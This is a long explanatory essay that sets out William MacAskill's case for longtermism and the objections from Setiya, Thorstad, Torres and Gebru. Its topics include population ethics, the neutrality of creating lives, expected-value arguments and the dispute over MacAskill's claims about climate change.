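# Critics of William MacAskill's longtermism, and his replies

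## What MacAskill argues and where his critics object

Longtermism is the view that making the very long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at Oxford, coined the word in 2017 and gave the view its best-known defence in *What We Owe the Future* (August 2022), a book for general readers. He is also a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible. MacAskill was slow to adopt longtermism. In 2009 he co-founded an organisation that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for causes such as malaria nets and deworming medicine, and he recalls in *The Case for Longtermism*, an essay for the *New York Times*, that the thought of helping unknown future people did not move him at first.

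The book drew enthusiastic reviews and some very hostile ones. Its critics include the MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya; David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute; and the philosopher Émile Torres and computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who have written together. They disagree with MacAskill about quite different things, and readers need to know the steps of his argument to see where each critic objects.

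### The three premises

MacAskill argues that future people count, that there could be a lot of them, and that we can make their lives go better.

MacAskill supports the first premise with small examples. A hiker drops a glass bottle, and a child later cuts herself on the shards. It seems not to matter whether this happens next week or in a hundred years. MacAskill argues that distance in time, like distance in space, does not make a person's pain less real. He claims only that future people's interests carry significant weight, not necessarily equal weight. We may owe more to our families, our fellow citizens and people whose work has benefited us, and future people belong to none of these groups.

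The second premise rests on arithmetic. If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammalian species does, and the population stays at its present size, about 80 trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for each person now alive. Nobody knows whether humanity will last that long, so the argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Longtermism*, Steele (2022) gives the example of a 1% chance of helping a trillion people. Its expected value is 10 billion people helped, which is more than the billion people another action would certainly help.

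The expected number of future people depends mostly on the largest possibilities. Suppose our best guess is 10 billion people per century for a million years. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, whereas a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred. Pessimism about our survival therefore reduces the expected number much less than one might think.

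MacAskill himself found the third premise, that we can affect the long-term future, the hardest to believe. He answers that we live at an unusual time. The world economy now doubles about every 19 years, where it once took many centuries, and growth at this pace cannot last more than a few thousand years. New technologies arrive quickly and society has not yet settled into a stable form, so a small action now might determine which form it takes. To judge whether an action is worth taking, he multiplies three quantities in the book: how good or bad the resulting state of affairs is on average, how long it lasts, and how far it depends on our action rather than happening anyway.

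Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of the book for the *Boston Review*, shows what happens when one puts these pieces together. Let humanity survive another million years, but at only a tenth of today's population of 8 billion. Counting roughly one generation to a century, that is 800 million people in each of ten thousand centuries, or 8 trillion in all. Now compare two actions. One saves a million people today. The other lowers the probability of extinction by 0.0001%, which is one in a million:

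8 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = 8 million lives in expectation.

Anyone who maximises expected well-being should take the second option and let the million die. Setiya presents this as a consequence of utilitarianism, the theory that morality requires us to maximise total well-being, but says that effective altruists need not be utilitarians. They can hold that we may favour those we love and may not violate some people's rights to help others. But he thinks that once someone has decided to give a tenth of her income to strangers and asks only where it will do most good, the chance of saving 8 trillion again outweighs saving the million.

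The calculation rests on two assumptions that are easy to miss. The first is that a life that never begins is a loss on the same scale as the death of a living person. The second is that if humanity escapes this particular danger, it will survive for the whole million years instead of succumbing to another danger a century later.

The argument also has a logical gap, which Plant (2023) illustrates with a joke in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but it hardly follows that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. That conclusion requires a comparison with the other things we could do, and Plant complains that the book neither makes one nor defines "key priority".

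### A key priority, or the most important one?

A comparison of that kind does exist, in MacAskill's academic work, but it supports a stronger claim. Strong longtermism is, roughly, the view that in the most important decisions we face today the best option is the one with the best effects on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend it in two versions, one about what is best and one about what we ought to do. The first has two clauses, both about the most important decisions that people and societies now face:

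1. any option that comes close to being the best overall also comes close to being the best for the far future; and
2. any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The far future means everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now. "Good" means good in prospect, given what we know when we choose, and the baseline is a world in which we waste the money or time. Greaves and MacAskill apply the thesis to a society or donor who can spend on any cause, and to a person choosing a career. They do not argue that it holds for all decisions.

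Greaves and MacAskill measure near-term good by malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with rough estimates of what $100 would achieve if spent on reducing three long-term dangers. These estimates depend on how many future lives one expects. The main estimate of future lives allows for space settlement and conscious digital beings, while the restricted one assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years.

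| $100 spent on | Main estimate (10²⁴ future lives) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 lives | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

All three options beat the nets on the first two estimates, but only AI does on the restricted estimate, and the AI figure has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century and suppose that a billion well-spent dollars would avert one such catastrophe in a hundred. So a reader who distrusts talk of galactic populations has to rely on a judgement about AI instead. They say the weakest points of their case include the cost-effectiveness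 numbers, our possible cluelessness about distant consequences, and the worry that it is fanatical to let tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine what we do.

The version about what we ought to do needs one more step, because many people deny that we must always do what is best. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and no serious moral prohibition applies, we ought to choose something close to the best option. They think decisions about donations and careers usually meet these conditions.

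*What We Owe the Future* asserts much less. MacAskill explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he co-founded. He said that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding future generations, and that he would be "a very happy man" if it reached 1%. Until then, he argued, it makes little difference whether the right figure is 1% or far more. He also said he is very confident of the weaker view but less confident of the stronger one, which he is "less happy to stand up in public and defend".

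Reich and Manuali, in *the long long long run*, ask whether the book compromises the logic of its argument for the sake of public relations. The suspicion has some basis. MacAskill first defined "longtermism" as what he now calls the strong view, and later applied the word to the milder claim partly because he expected the strong one to meet a lot of pushback. Setiya's multiplication, if sound, also seems to prove more than that the long term is one priority among several. On the other hand, a person can find an argument hard to fault and still hesitate to stake very much on it, which is roughly the position MacAskill described to his interviewer.

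The distinction matters because critics often attack the strong thesis and defenders then answer with the weak one. An objection that defeats the argument in the table above may not affect the weak thesis, which might say only that governments should prepare better for pandemics. But Plant observes that we already have ordinary reasons to care about pandemics, wars and AI, and he doubts that adding the far future to those reasons amounts to the "moral revolution" MacAskill announces in the book.

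### Survival, quality and the value of extra lives

MacAskill thinks we can improve the long-term future in two ways, by making civilisation more likely to survive and by making life better for whoever lives then. The term *existential risk* covers dangers of both kinds, human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a dictatorship that used AI to entrench itself for as long as civilisation lasts. MacAskill calls the second a *lock-in*, an event after which particular values or institutions persist for an extremely long time.

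Most of what we do leaves no trace after a few generations, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that either kind of effect could last if our actions now change the odds of the world entering a better "persistent state" rather than a worse one. A persistent state is a condition in which the world, once in it, tends to stay for a very long time. Extinction is the obvious example, since humanity will not evolve twice. Rule by an AI system that can copy itself and monitor everyone might be another.

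The two routes need different moral justifications. Improving the lives of people in the year 3000 is good on almost any view. Preventing extinction, as MacAskill said in the same interview, is "not actually benefiting future people" but making it possible for them to exist. Whether making their existence possible is good in itself, apart from preventing the deaths of people already alive, is a question in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

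A small example shows the main positions. Each life gets a score for its well-being, with zero for a life that is just barely worth living.

- World A has ten people at level 10, a total of 100.
- World B has the same ten people at level 10 and five more at level 8, a total of 140.
- World Z has 2,000 people at level 0.1, a total of 200.

On the *total view*, an outcome is better the greater its sum of well-being, so B is better than A because it adds five people with good lives. Many people feel that this addition doesn't make B better, since the first ten are no better off and nobody would have missed out if the other five had never existed. This is the *intuition of neutrality*, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. If this view is correct, most of the 8 million expected lives in Setiya's calculation don't count as a benefit,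 because they would not otherwise begin.

The total view ranks world Z above world A because Z's total wellbeing is double A's, even though everyone in A flourishes and lives in Z are scarcely worth living. However good life in A is, a large enough population in Z gives the same result. Philosophers call this the *repugnant conclusion*. MacAskill's own position is similar to the total view, but it subtracts a small fixed amount, the critical level, from each life's wellbeing before adding up. With a critical level of 0.05, Z still ranks narrowly higher, with a score of 100 to A's 99.5. A critical level of 1 would lower Z's score to minus 1,800, but only by counting lives that are worth living as making the world worse. Plant says that at a low critical level the view is practically the same as the total view, and that raising the level weakens the case for longtermism.

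MacAskill knows how unwelcome the repugnant conclusion is, but he and 28 other philosophers signed a public statement that this implication is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant worries that readers will take the statement as a sign that philosophers grudgingly accept the total view, when many still reject that view outright.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may rest on controversial views about the value of extra lives. They reply that the case for shaping AI does not, or not to the same degree, because in many of the bad AI scenarios a vast population exists either way and the question is how well it lives. This reply defends the case for shaping AI but does little to support the asteroid and pandemic rows of their table, where nearly all the value comes from people who would otherwise never be born.

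### Where each critic objects

Setiya objects to MacAskill's view of the value of survival. He calls MacAskill's premises simple and says that most people who worry about climate change would accept them. But he disputes the population ethics that turns them into a reason to ensure that "future civilization will be big", and he defends a version of neutrality against it. He can still hold that we should care how future people fare, if there are going to be any.

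Thorstad's main doubts are about the size of the expected future and our power to affect it predictably. In *The scope of longtermism*, he grants that a donor free to give to any cause could do far worse than choose a longtermist one, and that searching for dangerous asteroids plausibly does more good in the far future than the same money could do in the near term. But he thinks such opportunities are rare, because the effects of most actions fade over time. In other work he asks whether existential risk will ever fall low enough for humanity to survive for millions of years, and whether we know enough about distant consequences to act on them.

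Torres and Gebru object instead to what people might do in the name of a vast future, and to the movements longtermism came from, whose history they trace back to eugenics. MacAskill's *New York Times* essay denies that we must sacrifice the present for posterity and stresses that both often benefit from the same things, such as clean energy. He is stating his own view there, without referring to Torres or Gebru, and it does not settle their charge. They could be right even if all three premises are true, because people can act dangerously on a true doctrine. Equally, a disreputable history would not show that any of the premises is false.

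## Setiya: does it matter how many people will live?

In *The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya argues against valuing a larger future population for its own sake. His case runs roughly as follows.

1. Grant MacAskill's three premises.
2. They give us reason to improve the lives of whoever comes after us. They give us reason to make the future population large only if an additional good life makes the world better.
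3. Intuitively, it doesn't. This is the intuition of neutrality.
4. The total view implies otherwise, but it also leads to the repugnant conclusion, which is a reason to reject it.
5. MacAskill argues that neutrality contradicts itself, but he confuses "neither better nor worse" with "equally good".
6. So neutrality survives, and the trillions of people who would never live if humanity died out are not a loss in themselves.

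Setiya concludes that our ethical equations "are not swamped by small risks of extinction", a line that *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele 2022) quotes and disputes. In Setiya's example, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction outweighs saving a million people today if future people count, but saves only 8,000 people in expectation if we count just the 8 billion now alive. Setiya still thinks we may be doing much less than we should about pandemics and nuclear war, but his concern is for people who will exist anyway.

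He also compares three outcomes: world peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity, and extinction. Most of us would rank them in that order. Many people would see a larger gap between peace and the catastrophe, since the catastrophe kills 7.9 billion people and extinction only 80 million more. A longtermist sees a larger gap between the catastrophe and extinction, because the 80 million survivors could have trillions of descendants. Belshaw's *Population ethics* reprints a passage in which Setiya objects to how calm this makes MacAskill, who commissioned a study that found society would probably survive even a nuclear war on that scale.

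The comparison brings out an intuition but doesn't show that it is correct. People may think extinction is little worse than the catastrophe only because they are not picturing the descendants. Setiya therefore needs to defend neutrality against MacAskill's arguments.

### The child with migraines

Hyde (2023), in a hostile journal review also titled *What We Owe the Future*, lists five such arguments, three of them short. Almost everyone thinks it wrong to create a miserable person, and MacAskill argues that whatever makes this bad should make creating a happy person good. He also thinks the world is better because his happy nephews and nieces are in it. Finally, he cites a psychological study in which people tended to judge that adding a happy person is good and adding an unhappy one is bad.

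Hyde answers that what people think does not settle what they ought to think. That is true, but Setiya's case also starts from an intuition, and evidence that many people don't share it reduces its weight. Setiya has a better answer to the example of the nephews and nieces. He writes that once someone is born, we should welcome their existence as a good thing, but it doesn't follow that we should have seen it beforehand as an improvement. City Journal objects, asking how adding something good and nothing bad could fail to be an improvement.

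MacAskill takes his most careful argument from the philosopher John Broome. A woman has a vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will have a good life but suffer from migraines. If she takes supplements and waits, she will have a child without migraines. She could also have no child. On neutrality, having the child with migraines is neither better nor worse than having none, so the two options are equally good. By the same reasoning, having the healthy child and having none are equally good. Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, so neutrality implies that having the child with migraines is as good as having the healthy one, even though she should obviously wait.

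Setiya denies that "neither better nor worse" means "equally good". Two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. His example is the choice between being a philosopher and being a poet. If the two careers were exactly equal, a small raise for philosophers would make philosophy the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. The poet's life is on a par with the philosopher's at either salary, even though being a philosopher is better at the higher salary than at the lower one.

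In the same way, having no child can be on a par with each of the woman's other two options, even though having the healthy child is the better of those two. Steele gives a numerical example in which two people have well-being of 2 and 3, and we can add a third person at level 4 or level 5. Each addition is on a par with adding nobody, and adding the person at level 5 is better than adding the one at level 4, but these claims don't contradict each other.

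A commenter on the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's online reply to Setiya complained that Setiya had ignored transitivity, the principle that lets us chain comparisons. Chappell rejects neutrality, but he defended Setiya on this point. Ruth Chang, who developed the idea of parity, never meant it to be transitive, and "better than" can remain transitive even if "on a par with" is not. Setiya's reply therefore defeats the argument from migraines, at least for anyone who accepts that parity exists.

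Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to parity. He thinks the woman has a conditional obligation: if she has a child, she should have it in the way that avoids migraines. This explains why she should wait and implies nothing about whether a child would improve the world. Wolfendale argues that MacAskill overlooks this possibility because he treats every moral choice as a ranking of outcomes.

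Wolfendale makes a related reply to MacAskill's remaining argument, which concerns the fragility of identity. Tiny changes in timing alter which sperm fertilises which egg, so any large policy changes who will exist. A successful climate policy would replace the people who would otherwise have lived in 2200 with different, happier people, rather than make the same people better off. MacAskill argues that neutrality can't be right if it makes such replacements worthless. Wolfendale answers that we can have obligations to "those that come after us", whoever they turn out to be.

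### What parity costs

Parity has an awkward consequence, which Broome calls greediness. Steele illustrates it with four outcomes. The names below are added for clarity, and the numbers are levels of well-being.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | never exists |

D and E differ only in whether Cal exists, so if adding a life is neutral, they are on a par. F is better than E, since it has more total well-being and spreads it more equally. F can't be worse than D, because D would then be better than F, and therefore better than E, which it isn't. Yet the move from D to F harms Ben and adds a life that is supposed to be neutral, so Cal's existence has somehow offset Ben's loss.

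Adding a person can also stop a gain to someone else from making the outcome better. Moving from G to E benefits Ben and adds Cal at level 1. If E were better than G, then F, which is better than E, would also be better than G. But F and G differ only in Cal's existence and are on a par. So E is not better than G, even though Ben is better off in E.

Broome thinks this ruins neutrality as a guide to the long term. Global warming will probably change the size of the future population substantially, up or down, and if that change is neutral, it will cancel out the harm. We would then have to conclude that global warming is probably not bad. Steele replies that some versions of neutrality cancel out less harm, such as one that compares populations of the same size by their total well-being. Even so, she finds that adding enough lives barely worth living can offset any loss to people now alive,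 in the sense that the change is no longer worse, though it isn't better either. Critics fault longtermists for making a very similar claim.

She then returns to Setiya's three outcomes. Peace and extinction differ in how many people will live, so if neutrality is right, they are plausibly on a par, even though peace is enormously better for everyone now alive and their descendants would have excellent lives. Setiya began by saying that most of us rank peace above extinction, but his defence of neutrality seems to rule out that ranking.

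The same difficulty affects his arithmetic. If people who might never exist count for exactly zero, the choice is between 8,000 expected lives and a million, and saving the million is clearly better. But if they count for zero, adding a person is exactly as good as not adding her, and Broome's contradiction returns. If adding her is instead on a par with not adding her, the contradiction goes away, but saving the million is no longer clearly better, because an action with a small chance of adding trillions of lives is plausibly on a par with it. Small extinction risks then don't dominate the calculation, but it may not settle which action is better.

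One response is to limit neutrality. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, holds that adding people is neutral only under certain restrictions, such as that no other outcome would be better for those same people. She thinks Broome's argument makes some such restriction essential. In Steele's example, adding Cal at level 1 would not be neutral if we could have given him 3, so the first comparison in the chain would fail. The drawback is that whether an added life is neutral then depends on what else we could have done.

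### Utopia and the barren rock

Chappell objects that Setiya presents the repugnant conclusion as a problem for the total view but mentions no problems for neutrality. If creating happy people has no positive value, Chappell argues, the prospect of a future utopia is no better than that of a lifeless rock, and a good enough party for people alive now could more than make up for the end of humanity. He asks anyone who finds that trade acceptable to imagine that Cleopatra had made it two thousand years ago, in which case no one alive today would exist.

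Chappell adds that neutrality doesn't fully resolve the repugnant conclusion either. It keeps the vast, drab world from ranking above the flourishing one, but it implies only that the two are on a par, and most people want to say that the flourishing world is better. Chappell would rather look for a theory on which utopia is better than both the drab world and the rock. One candidate is a variable value view, on which extra lives add less and less value as the population grows. He admits that such theories have serious problems too.

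His other argument concerns a single life. A long enough life of barely pleasant moments would contain more total well-being than a century of bliss, and this seems as repugnant as the original conclusion. Nobody would avoid this result by being neutral about extra time, since that would make an early death harmless. He suggests that whatever theory handles the problem within one life could also handle it between lives. Setiya could reply that a person who dies early loses something, whereas a person who never exists does not, so we have a reason to treat the two cases differently.

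Readers made similar points in the comments on Chappell's essay. One objected to his talk of "extinguishing" future life, because the last members of a family who decide not to have children don't extinguish their lineage in the way a murderer would. A defender of neutrality can also think it good to create people if those already alive want humanity to continue, as most do. The same reader thought the Cleopatra example worked by making us imagine being deprived of our lives, whereas someone who never exists is deprived of nothing. Chappell answered that he was appealing instead to our being glad that we came into existence.

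Another commenter thought the party made the example too easy. If existing people had to give up their freedom, their life's projects or their lives, it would seem much worse to let the happiness of new people outweigh that loss. Chappell agreed that we needn't make such sacrifices, but explained this by our right to favour ourselves and those close to us. You may keep both your kidneys without denying that the lives of people who need one have value. The commenter replied that people who need kidneys exist and will suffer without them. A right to favour ourselves also doesn't help when everyone involved is a stranger, for instance if some people in the far future must suffer so that many more happy ones can live.

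In a talk for Long Now Boston's *Longtermism at the Crossroads* (2022), Setiya suggested that we should care about "the continuation of the human story" rather than the number of human lives. On his view, mere survival is not enough, because we still have injustice and ignorance to overcome and creativity to use. This gives him a reason to prefer a good future to extinction, and this reason doesn't get stronger as the number of future people grows. For a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk to outweigh a million lives, the rest of the human story would have to be worth about a trillion lives. He can reasonably doubt that it is, though he would need to say how much it is worth.

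### How much of longtermism depends on this

Plant, reviewing the book in the journal *Utilitas*, thinks MacAskill hides the dispute in his first premise. "Future people count" sounds obvious because most of us agree that a date of birth makes no moral difference. But nearly everyone in the far future is hypothetical, since whether they exist depends on what we do. MacAskill therefore needs the premise that hypothetical people count, which Plant expects readers to doubt. Plant also uses the fragility of identity against the premise that we can make future people's lives go better. If a policy means that Bob will exist instead of Angela, it has not made anyone's life go better, so the premise looks false.

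A longtermist who published a response to Plant turned this last argument around. If we bury millions of landmines set to explode in 200 years, we will change who is born, so the mines will not make the future worse for anyone who would otherwise have lived. Yet burying them is plainly wrong. Most philosophers have likewise given up the idea that an act can be wrong only if it makes someone worse off. The example shows that we can make the future worse without making it worse for anyone in particular. But it doesn't show that we must create people, because a defender of neutrality can condemn the mines for what they will do to whoever is alive when they explode.

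Plant's critic also accused him of exaggerating when he called neutrality a severe challenge to longtermism. Plant answered that he had not said neutrality would leave longtermism with no case. But he said longtermists put much of their effort into preventing extinction so that many happy generations can exist, and neutrality removes much or all of that benefit. The critic pointed out that existential risks also include lock-in under a dictatorship, which people would survive.

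MacAskill does not appear to have published a direct reply to Setiya, but in *What We Owe the Future* he had already considered what would follow if neutrality were true. Making the future good while civilisation lasts might then seem much more important than making it long. We would still want to avoid extinction because it would kill everyone alive and end art and science, but we "wouldn't regard the absence of future generations in itself as a moral loss". This is close to Setiya's conclusion. It assumes, however, that neutrality isn't so greedy that a change in the number of people cancels out other improvements, since policies that improve the future will usually change how many people live in it.

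Three years later, MacAskill gave the quality of the future much more weight. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) separates *Surviving*, the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, from *Flourishing*, how good the future will be if we do. To illustrate the difference, he uses numbers close to his own views, supposing that we have an 80% chance of surviving and can then expect a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one.

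- Removing all the risk to survival adds 20 percentage points of probability of a 10% future, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value.
- Making the future as good as possible if we survive adds 90 percentage points of value with a probability of 80%, a gain of 72%.

The second gain is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. MacAskill also thinks work on Flourishing is more neglected, because most people already want to avoid disaster for their own sake. But he is unsure how much anyone can do to improve a distant future, so he claims only that the two aims are "in the same ballpark of priority".

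MacAskill argues for the change on grounds of scale and neglect, not neutrality, and Setiya could not accept his calculation as it stands. It gives extinction a value of about zero and a good future a positive value, which neutrality rules out. Some of the difference in value between a 10% future and the best one may also be due to size. Setiya could still agree that, among futures of similar size, we have strong reason to bring about a better one.

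MacAskill also has doubts about size. In an online discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, he imagined a happy, peaceful civilisation that stays within the solar system for five billion years. He considered whether it would be right to exchange this for a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a civilisation 20 times the size. The total view favours the gamble because it doubles the expected well-being, but MacAskill found that choice "problematic". He said that longtermism does not need value to rise in proportion to the number of happy people. He added that theories on which value rises more slowly have serious problems too, and that he has no positive view he is excited about.

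## Torres and Gebru: is longtermism a dangerous ideology?

Setiya thinks MacAskill puts the wrong value on future lives, while Émile Torres worries about what people will do if they accept that value. Torres set out this worry in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a July 2021 essay in *Current Affairs*, and a year later accused MacAskill of playing down climate change. Torres and Timnit Gebru then argued that longtermism belongs to a family of movements with roots in eugenics. These charges rest on different evidence, so any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong.

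In the *Current Affairs* essay, Torres agrees that people who will live in a billion years matter as much as we do, and that we should make sacrifices to spare them the effects of climate change. But Torres rejects the further idea that we must bring enormous numbers of future people into existence.

### Tie-breakers

Torres begins with a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ people who might live if humanity settled the surrounding galaxies. The 10²³ estimate comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk". Since 0.00000000001% of 10²³ is 10 billion, Torres concludes that a longtermist should help those future people and leave the billion in poverty. To show that MacAskill reasons this way, Torres quotes a line he wrote with Hilary Greaves. They said that when we evaluate actions, we can often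 ignore the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

The quotation is accurate but comes from the 2019 draft, where Greaves and MacAskill placed it beside their definition of strong longtermism. They had replaced that definition by the time Torres's essay appeared. *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, an online summary of the changes, dates the new version to 14 June 2021. The tie-breakers sentence no longer accompanies the definition, and beside it Greaves and MacAskill now say they don't think the near-term benefits on offer are small "in any absolute sense".

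But they kept the idea. They write that where their thesis holds, one can identify the best options "by focussing in the first instance only on far-future effects". Torres quoted an old draft but did not misreport the position. The position is a method for ranking options, and someone who uses it can believe that present suffering is terrible but may still give nothing to relieve it.

The fullest replies came from people other than MacAskill. Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that longtermists are asking where a little extra money would do the most good, not where all of society's resources should go. When she wrote, longtermist causes received about $200 million a year, compared with roughly $60 billion spent on ice cream. Some of the longtermist money also helps people alive now, for example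 by preventing pandemics.

Balwit's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks longtermists are already depriving other causes of money. It is a weaker defence of the strong thesis, under which each donor should prefer the far future, with no stated stopping point. If many more donors followed that advice, Balwit would need another reason to keep money for malaria nets, such as diminishing returns on far-future spending.

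Balwit also accuses Torres of quoting selectively, mostly from Bostrom. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority "one, two, three and four", but leaves out the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom also called a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, which Torres omits, he says we should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad".

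Torres replied to Balwit line by line in *A Harmful Idea*, arguing that the concept of existential risk greatly influences Bostrom's conclusions, while the words "unimaginably bad" have no influence on them. That may be fair to Bostrom, but it leaves open how much of the criticism applies to MacAskill. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, had answered an earlier short book by Torres. He conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but thought that Greaves, MacAskill and their Oxford colleague Toby Ord had since restated longtermism without Bostrom's more unusual commitments.

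### Saving lives in rich countries

The passage that has done longtermism most damage comes from a 2013 doctoral thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that people in rich countries innovate and produce more, so saving them has larger effects on the future. Torres argues that this supports white supremacy, in an academic sense that means a system that preserves white people's advantages, whether or not anyone in it believes white people are superior. Many readers will not know that sense, and people Torres criticised were deeply offended.

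Balwit answers that Beckstead regards all lives as equally valuable in themselves and was comparing only their further effects. Other things are also not equal, because the same donation saves many more lives in a poor country. If saving a life cost a hundred times as much in a rich country, the effects on the future would have to be more than a hundred times as large to make up for it. She adds that Beckstead, while writing the thesis, gave thousands of dollars to poverty charities out of a student income of about $20,000 a year.

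Torres replied that Beckstead's generosity is beside the point, since the criticism is of an idea, and that the conclusion follows directly from the rest of Beckstead's argument. This seems right, at least on this point. If an action's value lies mostly in its effects over millions of years, then a person's usefulness to the future can decide whether we should save her or someone else. Balwit shows that the facts about cost probably favour the poor, but not that a longtermist would have any reason to favour them if those facts changed.

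MacAskill would face the same problem if he ranked rescues purely by their long-run effects, but Torres offers no passage in which he draws Beckstead's conclusion. Torres does say that Greaves has endorsed it, citing an interview in which she said there is "a clear place" for transferring money to the global poor but that something else may do even more good. Her remark puts longtermist causes above poverty relief without ranking rich people's lives above poor people's.

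### Could longtermism excuse an atrocity?

Torres thinks longtermism could justify harming people as well as neglecting them. Greaves and MacAskill's figures, like those in Setiya's example, imply that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can be worth a million lives. Torres repeats the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's worry that a political leader might believe this and act on it. In Häggström's example, this belief gives the leader a reason to attack Germany with nuclear weapons.

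In the reply to Balwit, Torres imagines two people. Joey hides a bomb that will kill a million people a thousand years from now. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million happy people from being born a thousand years from now. If all that matters is total well-being, these acts are equally bad, and anyone prepared to torture Joey to stop him should be prepared to torture Suzy too. Torres thinks torturing Suzy would be plainly wrong, even if torturing Joey were not.

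The example works against someone who believes both that possible people count as much as actual ones and that only outcomes matter. MacAskill sympathizes with the first belief but does not rely on the second. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about what we ought to do sets aside cases where a serious moral prohibition applies, such as one against torture. They also say their view would not justify the guillotine even if the French Revolution turned out to have good long-term effects, because rules against such serious harms are absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

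They published this a month before Torres's essay, so they were not replying to it, but it shows that MacAskill had already ruled out the inference Torres fears. Their main calculation also counts only far-future benefits that we can get "without net near-future harm", although a policy that hurt some people now and helped others more would still meet that "net" condition.

How much protection this gives depends on what "nearly" means. Greaves and MacAskill would let people break moral rules when enough is at stake, and on their figures, a rule that people could break whenever a million lives depended on it would be broken very often. To avoid this, they need to make the rules against killing and torture almost unbreakable, or else treat a tiny chance of saving trillions differently from the certainty of saving a million. Their point about alternatives is sensible, but a leader convinced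 that there was no alternative would ignore it.

Belfield correctly says that this is an old objection to every theory that judges acts by their consequences, and that longtermists need not hold such a theory. But in the usual examples, a disaster is almost certain to happen unless someone does a terrible thing. If the future is large enough, such a theory would justify doing the terrible thing to prevent even a very unlikely disaster.

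Balwit points out that Häggström supports longtermism and resents this use of his example, and she takes his warning as a sign that longtermists discuss the danger openly. She also argues that people drawn to longtermism are unusually careful not to cause harm. She wrote this before November 2022, when fraud came to light at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by one of effective altruism's largest donors. The good character of today's longtermists would not reassure Torres anyway, because Torres worries about who might take up the idea later.

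### Fifteen degrees

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill considers an unlikely worst case for climate change, in which humanity burns all the fossil fuel it can recover. He finds it "hard to see" how even 7 to 10 degrees of warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. His best guess is that farming would survive 15 degrees, because the heat "would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions".

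Torres sent the passage about farming to climate researchers and published their answers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2022, under the title *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*. Timothy Lenton, a professor of climate science at Exeter, called the claim "complete nonsense" and said that 3 degrees would already cause major problems for where people can live and farm. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies the collapse of civilisations, said that 10 degrees would expose billions of people to lethal heat and probably displace billions. He called it "silly and simplistic" to infer that civilisation would survive because crops would still grow in some places.

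The article spread widely, and MacAskill's claim was distorted along the way. *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022), a blog post that reprints Lenton's and Kemp's answers, attributes to him the view that a rise of 15 degrees would be acceptable. *Is our future to be decided by the people most isolated from reality?* (2023), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, repeats the climatologist Michael Mann's verdict that the argument is "bizarre and Panglossian at best". MacAskill never called such warming acceptable. He was asking whether it would end civilisation, and a catastrophe can kill billions without doing that.

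The most precise criticism of MacAskill's answer is in a reader's comment below Torres's article. The commenter first defends longtermists against Torres's charge that they paint a "rosy picture" of the climate crisis. The sources Torres cites for this predict hunger, mass poverty and many deaths. But the commenter then says that MacAskill missed the main point of his own source. Crops die at about 45 to 47 degrees, but maize and rice plants can survive and still lose nearly all their yield if the temperature reaches 30 to 34 degrees when they flower. If the commenter has read the source correctly, MacAskill's statement about lethal limits could be true and still not support his conclusion about farming.

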